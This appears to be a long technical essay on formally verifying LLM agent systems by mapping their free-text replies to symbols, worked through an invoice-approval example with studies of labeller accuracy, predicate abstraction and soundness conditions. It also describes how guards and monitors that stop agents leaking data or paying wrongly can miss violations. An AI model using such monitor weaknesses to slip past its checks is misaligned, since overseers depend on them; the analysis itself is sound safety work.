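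Eighty examples take only an afternoon to prepare, so the improvement from 72% to 96% is the main practical result. However, the test replies came from the same five models as the training replies, so the 99% may not hold for a model that writes differently.

Prompted labellers have improved a great deal since. Guo and colleagues used Grok 4.6 to label whether each of 1,568 model outputs carried out a given instruction, such as to translate the text shown. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same label on 1,549 of them and GPT-6 Astra on 1,532. On a separate sample of 100 outputs, three people were unanimous on 99, and Grok's labels matched theirs on all 99. The answer to this question was easy to see, but it is often harder to tell whether B has committed itself to a payment.

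### Labels that depend on the conversation

"Same as before" has no label on its own. If B approved the last invoice, it is probably an approval, and if B has just asked for corrections to this one, it repeats the request. The action map therefore needs the history h as a second input:

O : Σ* × H → Act ∪ {⊥}

where H is the set of possible histories. The formal model then has to keep whatever part of the history affects the label. The seventeen-state model of the payment process has no record of the last invoice, so it can't determine what "same as before" will do.

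The sender's identity is often the most useful part of the context. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a system that stops agents in different departments from leaking restricted information to one another or to outsiders. A program beside each agent intercepts its messages and identifies the data items they refer to. It finds the mentions in the text, uses the conversation so far to resolve vague ones, and then matches each to an entry in the department's records. If the research department's agent writes "the bug fix", the program looks among the projects this agent has been working on. In one version, a search by shared words and by the sender's department narrows the candidates to fifteen, and a small language model chooses among them.

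On 200 test scenarios, the full system reached an F1 score of 0.95. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of violations that raise an alarm.) Without the session information it fell to 0.83. Wu and Gong also tested the step in isolation, on twenty messages, with GPT-5 mini identifying both the data and the recipient:

| Reference in the message | Both identified correctly |
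|---|---|
| Exact name | 5 of 5 |
| Paraphrase | 5 of 8 |
| Vague, such as "the report" | 5 of 7 |

Twenty cases are too few to rank paraphrases against vague references. The model took "comp data" to mean the salary records when the phrase referred to the compensation bands, and it matched "the external team" to the wrong partner system. A model could likewise match an approver's "fine by me" to the wrong invoice.

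How much such errors matter depends on their direction. In tests of the whole system, Claude Opus 4.6 named exactly the right set of data items in 60.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-nano in only 30.5%, yet with either model 4.4% of the risky actions got through. Both models found about 81% of the items they should have. GPT-5.4-nano seems mostly to have added items that did not belong, and an extra item leads to an extra check rather than a leak. A false "approve" is likewise worse than a needless ⊥, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety. The designer needs a confusion matrix, which records the error rate for each pair of true and assigned labels.

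### Offers and acceptances

Of the settings studied, negotiation is the most similar to the payment example, because one message can bind both sides. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of agents divide 100 units of each of two goods. In the free-text condition, they used a set of patterns to determine whether an agent had accepted and on what terms. With Llama 3.1 8B, an early version of the patterns detected agreement in 70% of the negotiations. After correcting the patterns, they ran thirty new negotiations and found agreement in 90%.

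They then read the three remaining failures. In one, an agent had confirmed the agreed allocation without using the word ACCEPT. In another, the agent had written ACCEPT on the same line as the numbers, but the detector only recognized it on its own line. Both were real agreements, and counting them brings the success rate to about 97%. In the third, the agent had attached ACCEPT to its own new counter-proposal. A classifier based on meaning would probably have recognized the first two as agreements. The third has no correct label, because an agent can't accept an offer while replacing it with another.

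The audit covered only the apparent failures, not the 27 apparent agreements, some of which may have been conditional or confused. The corrected figure therefore accounts for missed acceptances but not false ones. In a system that moves money, false acceptances are the first errors to look for. In an auction from the same experiments, the first version of the software took the first number in each reply as the bid. One model numbered its reasoning steps, so the software misread its bids and made an agent that always bid its true valuation look less honest than it was.

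### Several translations that must agree

If one labeller is unreliable, a designer can use several and accept a label only when they agree. Amazon sells a service that works this way, Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models translate the policy into logical rules, which experts can inspect and correct. Three language models then each translate the chatbot's answer into premises and conclusions. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor's funds are at least 50 and the conclusion that the visitor may enter.

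A logic solver then compares what the translations imply, so two formulas that look different can count as agreeing. The confidence in a premise and its conclusion is the share of translations that imply "if the premise, then the conclusion" without contradicting the premise. By default, the service reports the translation as ambiguous unless all three agree. If they agree, the solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the premise, and the service answers "Valid" only if it does.

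The test used 563 questions and answers about policy documents, each run three times, for 1,689 decisions. An and colleagues made many of the faulty answers by deleting a condition from a correct one. B's reply loses its condition in the same way when "approved once legal signs off" becomes "approve".

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
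| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| Two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| All three agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |
| Three language models as judges, unanimous, no logic | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% |

The advertised figure of over 99% is the soundness in the third row. Soundness here is the measured share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, which has little to do with the soundness of an abstraction. An and colleagues acknowledge that this measure rewards abstention. A service that never approved anything would score 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67%. When all three translations had to agree, the service called 179 answers valid, or 10.6% of the total, and 10 of them were wrong. A payer who acts on approvals would care more about that error rate of one in eighteen than about the soundness score of 99.4%.

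The remaining 89.4% received no approval, including 962 decisions on answers that deserved one. The system produced no translation in five cases. The totals combine ambiguous translations with answers that the solver rejected, so they don't show what share of inputs received no verdict for lack of agreement. Comparing the first and third rows gives a rough idea of the effect of requiring agreement, which removed 148 correct approvals along with 17 wrong ones.

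Redundancy also helped less than it would have if the translations' errors were independent. A single translation led to wrong approval of 4.8% of the faulty answers. If three translations each had that error rate and erred independently, the expected number of wrong approvals would be well below one, but there were ten. Some probably came from the policy rules, which all three translations shared and which nobody had corrected by hand for this test. Others may have come from wording that misleads every model in the same way, as "Approved" might at the start of a conditional approval.

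### When people disagree about the label

All these accuracy figures assume that a correct label exists. In practice it is the label that human annotators chose, and they don't always choose the same one. Raw agreement can flatter them. If 90% of replies are approvals, two people who label at random in that proportion agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

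Two annotators who agree on 91% of such replies therefore have a kappa of only 0.5.

Agreement tends to be high where the text is plain, as with the 99 unanimous labels in the instruction test, and lower where it is ambiguous. Wu and Gong showed 24 security engineers, developers and compliance officers a sample of their system's decisions. On a five-point scale, agreement with the system averaged 4.7 and 4.8 for clear cases and 3.9 for ambiguous ones. Sometimes the ambiguity is in the source text. When An and colleagues formalised an airline's refund policy, they could not tell whether passengers whose flight left five hours late were owed a refund even if they had travelled. Three translations of that sentence could agree on a reading that the airline did not intend.

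Suppose ten managers read "I don't see why not". Eight take it as an approval, and two think that B should confirm. If the test set uses majority votes, the reply is labelled "approve", and a classifier that returns "approve" counts as correct. Dropping disputed items from the test set would remove this reply and make the classifier look better than it will be in use. If a second annotator matches the first on 90% of replies and a classifier matches the first on 95%, the classifier may partly have learned the first annotator's habits, so its higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it understands the replies better.

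For an executed label, the company can state in advance that only an explicit, unconditional yes counts as approval. "I don't see why not" would then be labeled ⊥, whatever B meant by it. Annotators would agree more often because they would be applying a rule rather than guessing B's intention. The earlier table counted that reply as an approval, so that entry would have to change.

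## How do yes-or-no predicates turn text into the states of a model?

The reply "Approved, but split it over two invoices and correct the date" both approves and requests changes, so a single label leaves something out. A designer can instead ask several yes-or-no questions about each reply and keep all the answers. Each question corresponds to a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a reply or of a state of the system. With k predicates, every reply or state becomes a list of k truth values, and the model checker works with these lists. This technique, called predicate abstraction, comes from the verification of ordinary programs, where a solver can work out the truth values.

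### Predicates over program variables

In 1997, Graf and Saidi, in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, wanted to check programs with infinitely many states. Some earlier methods required the user to write an abstract version of every operation and prove it correct. Theirs needs only a list of predicates φ1, ..., φk about the program's variables. These turn each concrete state s into a vector:

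h(s) = (φ1(s), ..., φk(s))

The model has a step from vector v to vector w if at least one concrete state with vector v has a step to a concrete state with vector w.

Suppose the payer counts approvals in a variable n, which starts at 0, and pays once n ≥ 2. If n ≥ 2 is the only predicate, then n = 0 and n = 1 become the same abstract state. To find where an approval leads from that state, the method uses PVS, a program that searches for proofs, to check whether adding 1 to n always makes n ≥ 2 true and whether it always leaves n ≥ 2 false. Neither holds, because 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 2. The model therefore includes both steps, one that stays below two approvals and one that reaches two.

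When PVS fails to find a proof that exists, the method treats the predicate as undecided and again includes both steps. A failed proof can add behaviour to the model but never remove any, so a safety property proved of the model also holds of the program. The method can need many proofs, because each vector can require two for every combination of operation and predicate, and each new predicate doubles the number of possible vectors. In 1997, this limited the method to a few thousand calculations of which vectors can follow a given one.

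Graf and Saidi recommend taking predicates from the program's conditions and from the property to be proved, and splitting compound conditions into their parts. In the payment example, the payer should pay only if a reply approves, states no condition and asks for no changes, which gives three predicates.

### Three predicates for one reply

For these predicates, "approves" means that B agrees to the payment, either immediately or on a condition. "States a condition" means that B makes this approval depend on something else. "Asks for changes" means that B wants the invoice altered. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, in that order, gives eight vectors:

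| Vector | Example | As a single label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | "Approved, please pay." | approve |
| 110 | "Approved once legal signs off." | none fits |
| 101 | "Approved, but split it over two invoices and correct the date." | approve or revise |
| 111 | "Approved once legal signs off, and correct the date." | none fits |
| 001 | "Correct the date and send it again." | revise |
| 000 | "No.", or an empty reply | reject, or ⊥ |
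| 010 | contradictory | |
| 011 | contradictory | |

The last two are contradictory because a reply can't attach a condition to an approval it doesn't give. Graf and Saidi exclude such vectors with a formula they call a dependency predicate, which here would be "if a reply states a condition, it approves". Which vectors are contradictory depends on the predicates' definitions. If "approves" meant agreeing to immediate payment, 110 and 111 would be contradictory instead, and "Approved once legal signs off" would become 010. Two annotators using different definitions would then assign different vectors to the reply even if they agreed about what B meant.

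Each approver has now either not answered or given one of six vectors. With seven possibilities for each of the two approvers, there are 49 combinations, and the paid state brings the total to 50 states, compared with 17 for the three labels. Payment follows only when both vectors are 100. The vectors also show why the system is holding an invoice. It can send an invoice that received a 110 to the lawyers and one that received a 101 back to its author, whereas a single ⊥ would not distinguish the two cases.

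Predicates still lose some information. "No" and an empty reply both become the vector 000, although they had different labels, reject and ⊥. If the system should ask again after silence but not after a refusal, it needs a fourth predicate, "refuses". Predicates also don't settle whether "I don't see why not" is an approval. If only an explicit yes counts, the reply becomes 000.

### When a solver cannot decide

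For program variables, a solver can often settle a question about infinitely many values at once. Wachter, Zhang and Hermanns use a solver that handles arithmetic in *Probabilistic Model Checking Modulo Theories*. If two of the predicates are i < N − 1 and i = N − 1, the solver can rule out every vector in which both are true without trying specific numbers. No comparable procedure exists for the predicate "this reply states a condition". A person or a classifier has to read each reply, and the answer applies only to that reply.

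A reader's mistakes also have different consequences from a prover's. When a prover fails to find a proof, the predicate stays undecided and the model remains conservative. But a reader who misses the condition in "Approved, assuming legal is happy" records a definite 0, so the payer treats the approval as unconditional and pays.

A designer can copy some of the prover's caution by letting the reader answer "unsure". Graf and Saidi's abstract states already allow this, since each predicate can appear as true, as false or not at all. An approval that might be conditional would then stand for both 100 and 110, and the payer would pay only if both vectors allowed it. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't help when the reader confidently misclassifies a reply such as "assuming legal is happy".

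Predicates over variables are safer than predicates over text wherever they can replace them. If the lawyers record their sign-off in a database field, the payer can check that field instead of interpreting a message from them. B's reply is harder to replace with a variable, at least while B belongs to another company.

### Adding probabilities

Predicates also work for models that include chance. Wachter and his co-authors describe a program that counts i up from 0 to N. At each pass, i increases by 1 with probability 0.9 and stays the same with probability 0.1. If it stays the same at i = N − 1, the program enters a bad state. N can be any whole number above 2, so this is an infinite family of programs. With the predicates i < N − 1, i = N − 1 and "bad", the whole family reduces to four reachable vectors. Their tool computes that the probability of reaching the bad state is at most 0.1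 for every N, which here is also the exact probability. In general, their method guarantees only an upper bound, because the model may contain sequences of steps that the program can't take.

The 0.9 and 0.1 are written in the program. Nobody has written down how often B attaches a condition, so a developer has to estimate it from records of past behaviour. *Automatically Verifying Discrete Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2018) describes a method of this kind, which learns a probabilistic model from a system's logs. The basic calculation is to convert each logged state into a vector, count how often each vector follows each other vector, and turn the counts into probabilities. Suppose the log contains 200 of B's replies:

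| Vector | Replies | Share | Share after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| 110 | 20 | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| 001 | 12 | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| 101 | 10 | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 000 | 8 | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 111 | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 010 and 011 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

B never gave a conditional approval that also asked for changes. If the developer used the raw shares, the Markov chain would give such a reply zero probability, although B could still send one. Smoothing prevents this by adding one imaginary reply to each of the six possible vectors, so a vector seen m times gets probability (m + 1)/(200 + 6). The contradictory vectors keep zero probability because the definitions rule them out.

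The size of the log limits the precision. To be at least 1 − δ sure that an observed share lies within ε of the true probability, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent replies, where N is now the number of replies. For a margin of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 185, so the log of 200 is just long enough. For a margin of one point, it is 18,445. This covers a single probability. A chain contains many, and small errors in them can add up over a long run, so a guarantee about the whole model usually needs more data.

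The 2018 method assumes that the logs capture enough of the system's behaviour. When it finds a counterexample, it bounds the probability that the counterexample is spurious, meaning that the real system could never produce it. This bound is weaker than what a solver provides for a program, but it seems to be the most that logs can support.

Software can evaluate the predicates exactly if the logs hold measurements from a simulator, such as a car's speed or whether a stove is on. When the logs hold conversations, a reader has to judge the predicates, and the reader's mistakes affect every count. A longer log repeats those mistakes. B's verdict on a corrected invoice probably also depends on which corrections B asked for, but the Markov chain can't reflect this because the vector 001 doesn't record them.

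### Predicates written by a language model

Someone also has to write the predicates, which takes a lot of work for a large system. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write them. The system checks workflows, which are written plans of the steps an agent should take and their order. For each step, the language model reads the instruction and lists the predicates that must hold before the step (its preconditions) and those that should hold after it (its postconditions). Software based on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, then tests whether each step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps should have established.

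Some of the predicates have exact definitions. For example, one might state that a variable matches a given JSON schema. Others are only described in English. The proof treats these as names, and when the agent runs, a second language model can judge whether they hold.

To check how reliable the annotations were, the team manually reviewed twelve workflows with 165 steps and 1,460 predicates. They found 36 errors, a rate of 2.47%. In 34 cases, a condition on a variable was too permissive, mostly in preconditions. The other two were weak conditions on how information moves through the workflow, both in a workflow that had already failed the check. Correcting all 36 errors did not change any workflow's verdict. The team concluded that the procedure was reliable for these workflows.

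That limited conclusion is fair, but the result is weaker than it looks. The main experiments used six workflows that had passed and six that had failed. Making a precondition stricter gives Lean more to prove, so it can never turn a failure into a pass. Most of the corrections therefore could not have changed the verdicts on the six failures, and the test rests mainly on the six passing workflows. Even if those were a random sample, six unchanged verdicts would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of change as high as 39%.

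The workflows also came from a single language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and covered only two tasks, fixing software bugs and answering questions about research papers. One permissive precondition could matter much more in a payment system. If the payer's precondition is "both replies approve" and omits "and neither states a condition", the workflow passes and the lawyers never see the invoice. With about 120 annotations per workflow, a rate of 2.47% means about three errors in an average workflow, and one such omission is enough to cause this failure. The rate also applies to a language model reading instructions before the system runs, and doesn't measure how often a model would misjudge B's replies.

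Leaving out predicates had a much larger effect. Of 40 workflows for the questions about papers, 21 failed the full check. When Wang, Huang and colleagues removed the predicates that describe the workflow as a whole, such as the requirement to judge each answer option independently, only 8 still failed.

### Missing predicates and refinement

Removing some of the predicates in Lean4Agent lets faulty workflows pass, because the predicates state requirements. In predicate abstraction, they describe the system's states, and a missing one usually causes false alarms instead.

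With n ≥ 2 as the only predicate on the payer's counter n, the model allows one approval to lead from "fewer than two" to "at least two", so a model checker will report a run in which a payment follows a single approval. The real payer can't do this, since n starts at 0 and a single approval only raises it to 1. This spurious counterexample appears because the model treats n = 0 and n = 1 as one state. Adding the predicate n ≥ 1 separates them. The first approval then leads from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and the model checker can prove that every payment follows two approvals.

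*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, automated this process in 2000. Its small example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If the model merges green and yellow into "go", it can stay in "go" forever, which looks like a counterexample to the claim that the light always turns red again. The algorithm checks whether the real program can produce the counterexample. If it can, the counterexample is a real error. Otherwise, the algorithm splits an abstract state to remove the counterexample and runs the model checker again. Finding the split that keeps the model smallest is NP-hard, which in practice means too slow for large models, so the algorithm uses a faster method that may split more than necessary.

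After three rounds of refinement, the new method found a subtle error in an industrial chip design from Fujitsu. The design had about 500 latches, each of which stores one bit, and two existing model checkers had been unable to verify it.

Adding one well-chosen predicate is sometimes enough to make a model precise enough for a proof. Graf and Saidi tested their method on the alternating bit protocol. The sender attaches a bit to each message and flips it for the next one, so that the receiver can recognise repeats. The protocol is correct if the receiver's list of messages always equals the sender's, except that it may lack the newest one. Two predicates about the bits gave a model with five states, built in 68 seconds, but it was too coarse to prove the protocol correct. Graf and Saidi then added the predicate that the message last sent is the newest one on the sender's list. The refined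 model had the same five-state graph, and every state now satisfied the correctness property.

This loop depends on telling whether a counterexample is spurious, and for text that is often impossible. Suppose B may answer again after someone corrects the invoice. The model then contains an endless run in which B asks for changes, receives a corrected invoice and asks for changes again, much like the traffic light that stays in "go". A developer can check the traffic light's program to find out whether this can happen, but can only test B by trying out conversations. If B keeps asking for changes in one of them, the counterexample is worth taking seriously. Otherwise, it may be spurious, or the tests may have missed the conversation that triggers this behavior.

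One way to remove the endless run is to have the software stop after three rounds. "Fewer than three rounds so far" is a predicate over a program variable, so a solver can decide it without predicting what B will write.

### Mappers in automata learning

Automata learning deals with systems whose code is unavailable, as B's code is to the payer when B belongs to another company. A program called the learner sends inputs to the system, records the outputs and builds a state machine consistent with them. The learner needs a small alphabet, but the system exchanges full protocol messages, so a component called a mapper translates between the two. *Model Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, describes how the mapper turns each abstract symbol into a concrete message, sends it, and turns the response back into a symbol. One project used a mapper to study the servers that control botnets, which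 are networks of hijacked computers.

The mapper's translation can depend on earlier messages, as the action map's can when it takes the history h as a second input. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager report in *A Theory of History Dependent Abstractions for Learning Interface Automata* that an earlier framework with this feature produced models of parts of TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic, and SIP, which sets up internet calls.

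Researchers usually define mappers by hand, and a mapper can merge messages that the system treats differently. Suppose users register a password on a server and then log in. If the mapper turns every login message into the symbol LOGIN, the sequence REGISTER, LOGIN sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The server is deterministic, so the mapper must have merged two kinds of message. Splitting LOGIN into "same password as registered" and "different password" solves the problem. Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues automate such splits in *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement*, whenever an overly coarse abstraction makes the behaviour look nondeterministic. Their method covers a restricted class of systems, which can test whether two pieces of data are equal but can't calculate with them.

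The test is less conclusive for language-model agents, because a model that samples its words at random can reply differently to the same message, so a developer would have to compare how often each reply occurs. Suppose that approver A reads B's messages before answering and approves 90% of the invoices for which B's label is "approve". If A approves 98% of them when B's text contains no condition and 58% when it contains one, the label omits something that A reacts to, and the developer should split the label.

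Translating symbols into text causes another problem. To test how A reacts to an approval, the mapper has to write one. If it always writes "Approved, please pay", the learner only finds out how A reacts to that sentence, and the state machine may be wrong for other approvals such as "Fine by me" or "I don't see why not".

Differences in behaviour cannot reveal that an executed label covers more than one kind of reply. The payer reacts to every approve in the same way, including those that came from conditional approvals, so a learner would find no reason to split the symbol however long it observed the payer. Someone has to read what B wrote to discover that approve covers two kinds of reply.

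## When does a proof about symbols also hold for the text?

The label "approve" can cover both "Approved, please pay" and "Approved once legal signs off", and a model checker that works on labels treats the two replies alike. The checker's proof still holds for the real system if every step the real system can take has a matching step in the model. A map from free text to symbols can easily violate this requirement.

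### The soundness condition

A real state s contains everything that can influence what happens next. For a language-model agent, this includes the progress of the task, the agent's memory and its history of tool calls, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods. As in predicate abstraction, h(s) is the model state that stands for s. When an agent in state s emits a text w, which the action map labels O(w), the system moves to a new state s'. The model is sound for a safety property if three conditions hold:

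1. The model starts in h(s₀), where s₀ is the real starting state.
2. For every reachable state s and every text w that an agent can emit there, if w leads to s', the model has a step labelled O(w) from h(s) to h(s').
3. If s is a bad state, then h(s) is a bad state too.

Steps by ordinary code, such as the payer's, also need a matching step in the model.

To prove this, take any real run s₀, s₁, s₂, ... in which the texts w₁, w₂, ... cause the moves. The model starts in h(s₀), by the first condition. Suppose it has followed the run as far as h(sᵢ). Since sᵢ is reachable, the model has a step labelled O(wᵢ₊₁) from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁), by the second condition. By induction, the model can follow the whole run. If some sₙ were bad, h(sₙ) would also be bad, and the model could reach it. The model checker has ruled that out, so no real run reaches a bad state.

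Luo (2023), in *Automated Verification of Propositional Agent Abstraction for Classical Planning*, uses the same kind of condition, with one map for states and another for sequences of actions. The terms are easy to misread, because Luo calls a model that meets this condition "complete" and uses "sound" for the reverse, where every step in the model corresponds to a real one. Luo proves that a complete model exists exactly when every state that the modelled actions can reach has a counterpart in the model. The payment model therefore needs a state for the case where B's reply is unreadable, however rare that is.

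The hardest part of the second condition is that it must hold for every text. If B gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 times, a test with 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of missing it. *BEAVER* (2025) addresses this for open-weight models by exploring the distribution of possible replies rather than sampling from it, which gives guaranteed bounds on the probability that a reply to a given prompt has some property. But each bound covers only one prompt, and B gets a new prompt with each invoice.

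Data can provide a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) study machines that steer using a neural network's interpretation of camera images. They call a model statistically sound if it includes the real system's behaviour with a stated confidence over the data used to build the model. This confidence applies to the environment that produced the data, so they separately estimate how likely the model is to fit a new environment. A new version of B's language model would presumably count as a new environment.

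Some proofs about language-model agents aren't meant to cover every text the model could write. In Lean4Agent, Wang and colleagues assume that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model *can* produce a result that meets its postconditions. One such result is enough to satisfy this assumption, so a workflow that passes the check can succeed but may also fail.

### How the condition fails in the payment system

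The seventeen-state model has steps only for approve, reject and revise, so once both approvers have answered, "both labels are approve" and "neither label is reject or revise" are equivalent in the model. A programmer could write either test into the payer, and the model checker would pass both versions. But if A has approved, B sends an empty reply and O returns ⊥, the first version withholds the payment and the second pays. The proof does not cover this case because the model has no step labelled ⊥.

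In Chattopadhayay and Halder's system, the software resolves each ⊥ before anything else happens. It queries the language model once more and, if the second reply is also malformed, takes a fixed default action. In one of their test problems, where the agent has to work out which door hides a tiger, the default is to listen again. A formal model without ⊥ can be sound for such a system, provided it allows the default action wherever a malformed reply could occur.

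A text can also have an effect that its symbol lacks. Suppose B can edit invoices and, in one reply, changes the bank details and writes "Approved, and I've updated the bank details". O returns approve, which in the model changes only B's vote. If the model also records whether A has approved the current version of the invoice, that record is now wrong, because A approved the old bank details. A model that ignores versions avoids this error, but it can't express the requirement that A approved the version the company pays.

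One option is to leave free text out of the proof. In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026), a language model can propose three types of communication, Call, Message and Announce. The proofs cover only Call, whose effect is exact because the two agents exchange all the secrets they know. Message and Announce have no step in the formal model. Adding them would require a language for their content, rules about who receives and observes them, a policy on truth and ambiguity, and exact preconditions and effects. Designers who model other kinds of free text take on roughly the same work.

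The last failure comes from context. Suppose the payer pays when its count of approvals, n, reaches 2. B writes "Approved", which raises n to 1. A reminder then goes out by mistake, B writes "Approved" again, and n reaches 2 although A has never answered. B's two replies have the same words and the same label, but the second releases the money. The seventeen-state model lets each approver answer only once, so it has no step for B's second reply.

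Recording who has approved would fix the payer. More generally, a designer can either add the relevant context to the formal model's states or prevent it from mattering. Chattopadhayay and Halder restart the language model at every step with a prompt built from the current state, so its replies can't depend on an earlier conversation that the formal model leaves out. But this wouldn't have stopped the payer from counting B twice.

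### Executed and descriptive labels

For an executed label, most of the soundness condition holds by construction. Let p be the protocol state, meaning the votes that the software has recorded, and let δ(p, a) be the next protocol state after symbol a. When B writes w, the software computes

p' = δ(p, O(w))

If the model uses the same table δ, it has a step labelled O(w) from p to p', even if O picks its symbols at random. This argument holds only if δ has an entry for ⊥ and the text can't change the protocol state in any other way, such as through B's access to the invoice. If both conditions hold, a misreading can't invalidate the proof about protocol states.

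The proof shows only that no payment is made unless both replies were labelled "approve". To conclude that no payment is made unless both approved, the company also needs to establish that O returns "approve" only for texts that really approve. A model checker can't establish this, because the texts are not in the model.

The design by Nasiri and colleagues uses executed labels for its calls. The language model proposes a call, a symbolic component called the Guard checks it against an exact record of what each agent knows, and another component updates the record. Suppose a call between agents a and b is allowed only if a doesn't yet know b's secret. The Guard permits the first call and denies a second, whatever argument the language model outputs. A human reviewer's approval doesn't make a failed condition true either. The reviewer can authorise a new action or a change of rule, but the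 action must still pass the Guard.

Now suppose the company replaces the payer with a third language model, which reads both replies and decides whether to pay. O still labels the replies, but only for a log that someone compares with the formal model. The labels have become descriptive. The table shows what happens if A has already approved and the model includes ⊥:

| B's reply | Label | Formal model | Payer that acts on labels | Payer that reads the text |
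|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Approved once legal signs off." | approve | pays | pays | waits for the lawyers |
| "I don't see why not." | ⊥ | does not pay | does not pay | pays |

The model and the system agree in both rows with the original payer, even when the lawyers never see the invoice, but disagree in both with the new payer. In the first row, the model follows a run that never happened, since the real payer is still waiting. This is the safer of the two errors, but it makes the model useless as a record of what the company has paid. The second row is worse for the proof, because the real system pays from a state in which the model doesn't allow payment.

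A descriptive label can still support a sound model, but the requirement is much stronger. The model must include, as a step after approve, every action the reader might take after any text labelled approve. If the label covers both plain and conditional approvals, the model must allow both payment and waiting. If the reader might pay after some text labelled ⊥, the model must also allow payment after ⊥, and the safety property then correctly fails in the model.

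Many systems use both executed and descriptive labels. If A reads B's reply before voting, while the payer acts on its label, that label is executed for the payer and descriptive for A. Showing A only the label would make it easier to prove things about A's behaviour, but A would then never learn about the lawyers. I don't think that is always an improvement, since A might have caught the error.

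### When the agent's choice does not matter

At each decision point, the seventeen-state model has a step for every symbol, and the model checker explores all of them. This nondeterminism lets the model leave out which reply B prefers, so nobody has to predict what the language model will do. With executed labels, the company can replace B's model or rewrite its prompt without repeating the check, whereas the Markov chains of Gross and colleagues have to be rebuilt after each such change.

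Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, takes this approach to its extreme by treating the language model as an adversary that may request anything. An interface maps each request to one of the declared capabilities, or to ⊥ if the request matches none of them. With 10 capabilities there are 11 outcomes per request, so a session of 8 requests has 11⁸ possible sequences, or about 214 million, which a computer can enumerate.

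Such a check gives only worst-case answers. The model includes runs in which B rejects every invoice, so the check can't show that the company ever pays anyone, or how often.

The proof also covers only the effects that the symbols have. B might approve an invoice and quote confidential contract terms in the explanation. Exploring approve, reject and revise will never find that leak, because none of the three symbols represents disclosing information. Metere therefore excludes sensitive information in plain messages from the guarantee, along with side channels such as timing.

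### What a group of agents can achieve

In a safety proof, extra steps in the model cause false alarms at worst. But a company may also want to know what its agents can do, for example whether A and B together can get a valid invoice paid whatever anyone else does. Such claims can be expressed in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), where this one is ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F paid and F means "eventually". Albayaydh and Zhao describe the extended version, ATL*, as the dominant specification language for verifying multi-agent systems. In August 2026, they knew of no work that had used this kind of verification to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol.

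For claims about ability, an extra step in the formal model can produce a false proof. Suppose B's software accepts approve only for invoices up to $100,000, and the formal model doesn't record amounts. To be sound for safety, the model needs an approve step for B, since B can approve the small invoices. The model checker then reports that A and B can get any invoice paid, which is false for the large ones. Extra steps for an opponent cause the reverse error. If a finance director can block a payment only before the second approval, but the model allows blocking at any time, the checker will miss an ability that A and B have.

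So the model should give the group no more power than it has, and its opponents no less. Alur, Henzinger and their co-authors turned this into an exact condition in 1998. *Alternating Refinement Relations* defines it as a game between an antagonist, who tries to expose an ability that exists only in the model, and a protagonist, who tries to match every move. Each round starts from a model state and a real state:

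1. The antagonist chooses actions for the group in the model.
2. The protagonist chooses actions for the group in the real system.
3. The antagonist picks the next real state from those that the protagonist's choice allows, which amounts to choosing for everyone outside the group.
4. The protagonist picks a next model state that the antagonist's first choice allows and that looks the same as the real one.

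If the protagonist can always continue, then whatever this group can do in the model, it can also do in the real system. Alur and colleagues also prove the converse, that if all the group's abilities carry over, the protagonist can always continue. On a large invoice, the antagonist wins by choosing "approve" for both A and B, because the model then pays and the real system doesn't, whatever the protagonist picks.

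A safety property is an ability claim for an empty group, so everyone counts as an opponent. The first two steps then disappear. The antagonist picks a real step and the protagonist must find a matching model step, which is essentially the soundness condition from the start of this section.

Checking agents one at a time can miss the loss of an ability that they have only together. In the game, approvers A and B can force a payment together, but neither can alone. If the only thing observed is whether money moves, a real system whose payer is switched off passes the check for A and the check for B, but fails the check for both together. Alur and colleagues show more generally that two groups can each keep all their abilities while losing some that they had jointly.

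Whether a proof holds for the text also depends on what each agent knows. "Approve if legal has signed off, otherwise ask for changes" is a strategy that B can follow only if someone tells B about the sign-off. *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2017) therefore requires strategies to be uniform, meaning that an agent acts the same way in all states that look the same to it. The paper assumes agents have no memory of earlier states. A language model with the whole conversation in its prompt is closer to an agent with perfect recall, and for such agents, checking ATL under partial information is undecidable. *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone) avoids this problem by using simpler models in which agents see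 everything, but its method sometimes gives no answer.

A language model gives almost any text some probability, so B can literally write an approval of any invoice that its software lets it approve. But someone who asks whether A and B can get an invoice paid probably wants to know whether they would, and ATL doesn't cover that.

### True, false or unknown

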